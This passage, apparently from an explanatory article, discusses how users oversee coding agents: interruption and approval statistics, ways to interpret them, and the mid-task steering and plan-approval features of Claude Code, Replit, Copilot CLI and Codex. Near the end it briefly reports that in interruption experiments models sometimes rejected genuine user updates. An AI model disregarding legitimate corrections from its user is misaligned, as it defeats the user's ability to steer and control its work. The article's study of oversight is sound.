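Anthropic mentions two of several other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the product's original settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. A beginner who dislikes what the agent is about to do can refuse the request, while someone who has turned requests off has to interrupt, so the same objection would be recorded as a refusal in one case and an interruption in the other.

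Longer turns could also produce the increase in interruptions. A user who interrupts about once in every 15 minutes of the agent's work would interrupt roughly 5% of 45-second turns and 9% of 81-second turns, without watching any more closely. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up earlier. And because the two trends are averages, the users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt.

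Anthropic could separate these explanations by following the same people over time and counting their interruptions per minute of the agent's work, on tasks of similar difficulty, with and without automatic approval. It could add up refusals and interruptions to see whether people object more often overall or just in a different way. It could also check whether the interruptions came before serious mistakes, which would show whether people were watching effectively.

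The academic evidence is inconclusive. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits Anthropic's reading. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review requests less closely and didn't use more safeguards to compensate. The researchers propose testing whether people who watch and interrupt pay less attention to approvals. At Anthropic itself, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. So more experience with an agent doesn't always mean more intervention, particularly when the agent is also improving.

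### Reaching an agent while it works

Several coding agents now let users send a correction without stopping the run. In Claude Code, if a user sends a message while the agent is using tools, the agent reads it once those tools finish, within the same turn. Anthropic also documents a shortcut, Ctrl+Enter, that sends the message immediately. If the agent's current work can continue in the background, it does. Otherwise, the shortcut interrupts the turn. Pressing Esc always interrupts the turn.

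Other makers separate corrections from requests for later. Replit's agent offers "Steer", which adds a message to the current work, and "Queue", which saves it for the next turn. Replit says steering is the default. In Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, GitHub treats anything the user types during a task as steering. GitHub's toolkit for developers who build on Copilot has an immediate mode for steering. GitHub gives the example of a user who asks for one way of handling logins, then switches to another while the agent is working. In Codex, users can press Tab to save a command for the next turn, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*.

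The choice of when to deliver a message matters because some changes, such as a different login method, are more urgent than a request to fix the tests as well. These features deliver the message, but the model still has to act on it, and in the interruption experiments models sometimes rejected genuine updates. A message that joins a turn can also correct the agent without stopping it, so usage records that count only interruptions may miss the correction.

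Users can also correct the plan before the agent changes anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the project until the user approves the plan. The user can send it back with comments or press Ctrl+G to edit it in a text editor. One of the approval options also switches the session to auto mode. After that, the user may not get another routine request for approval, so they have to notice any mistake they missed in the plan while the agent works.
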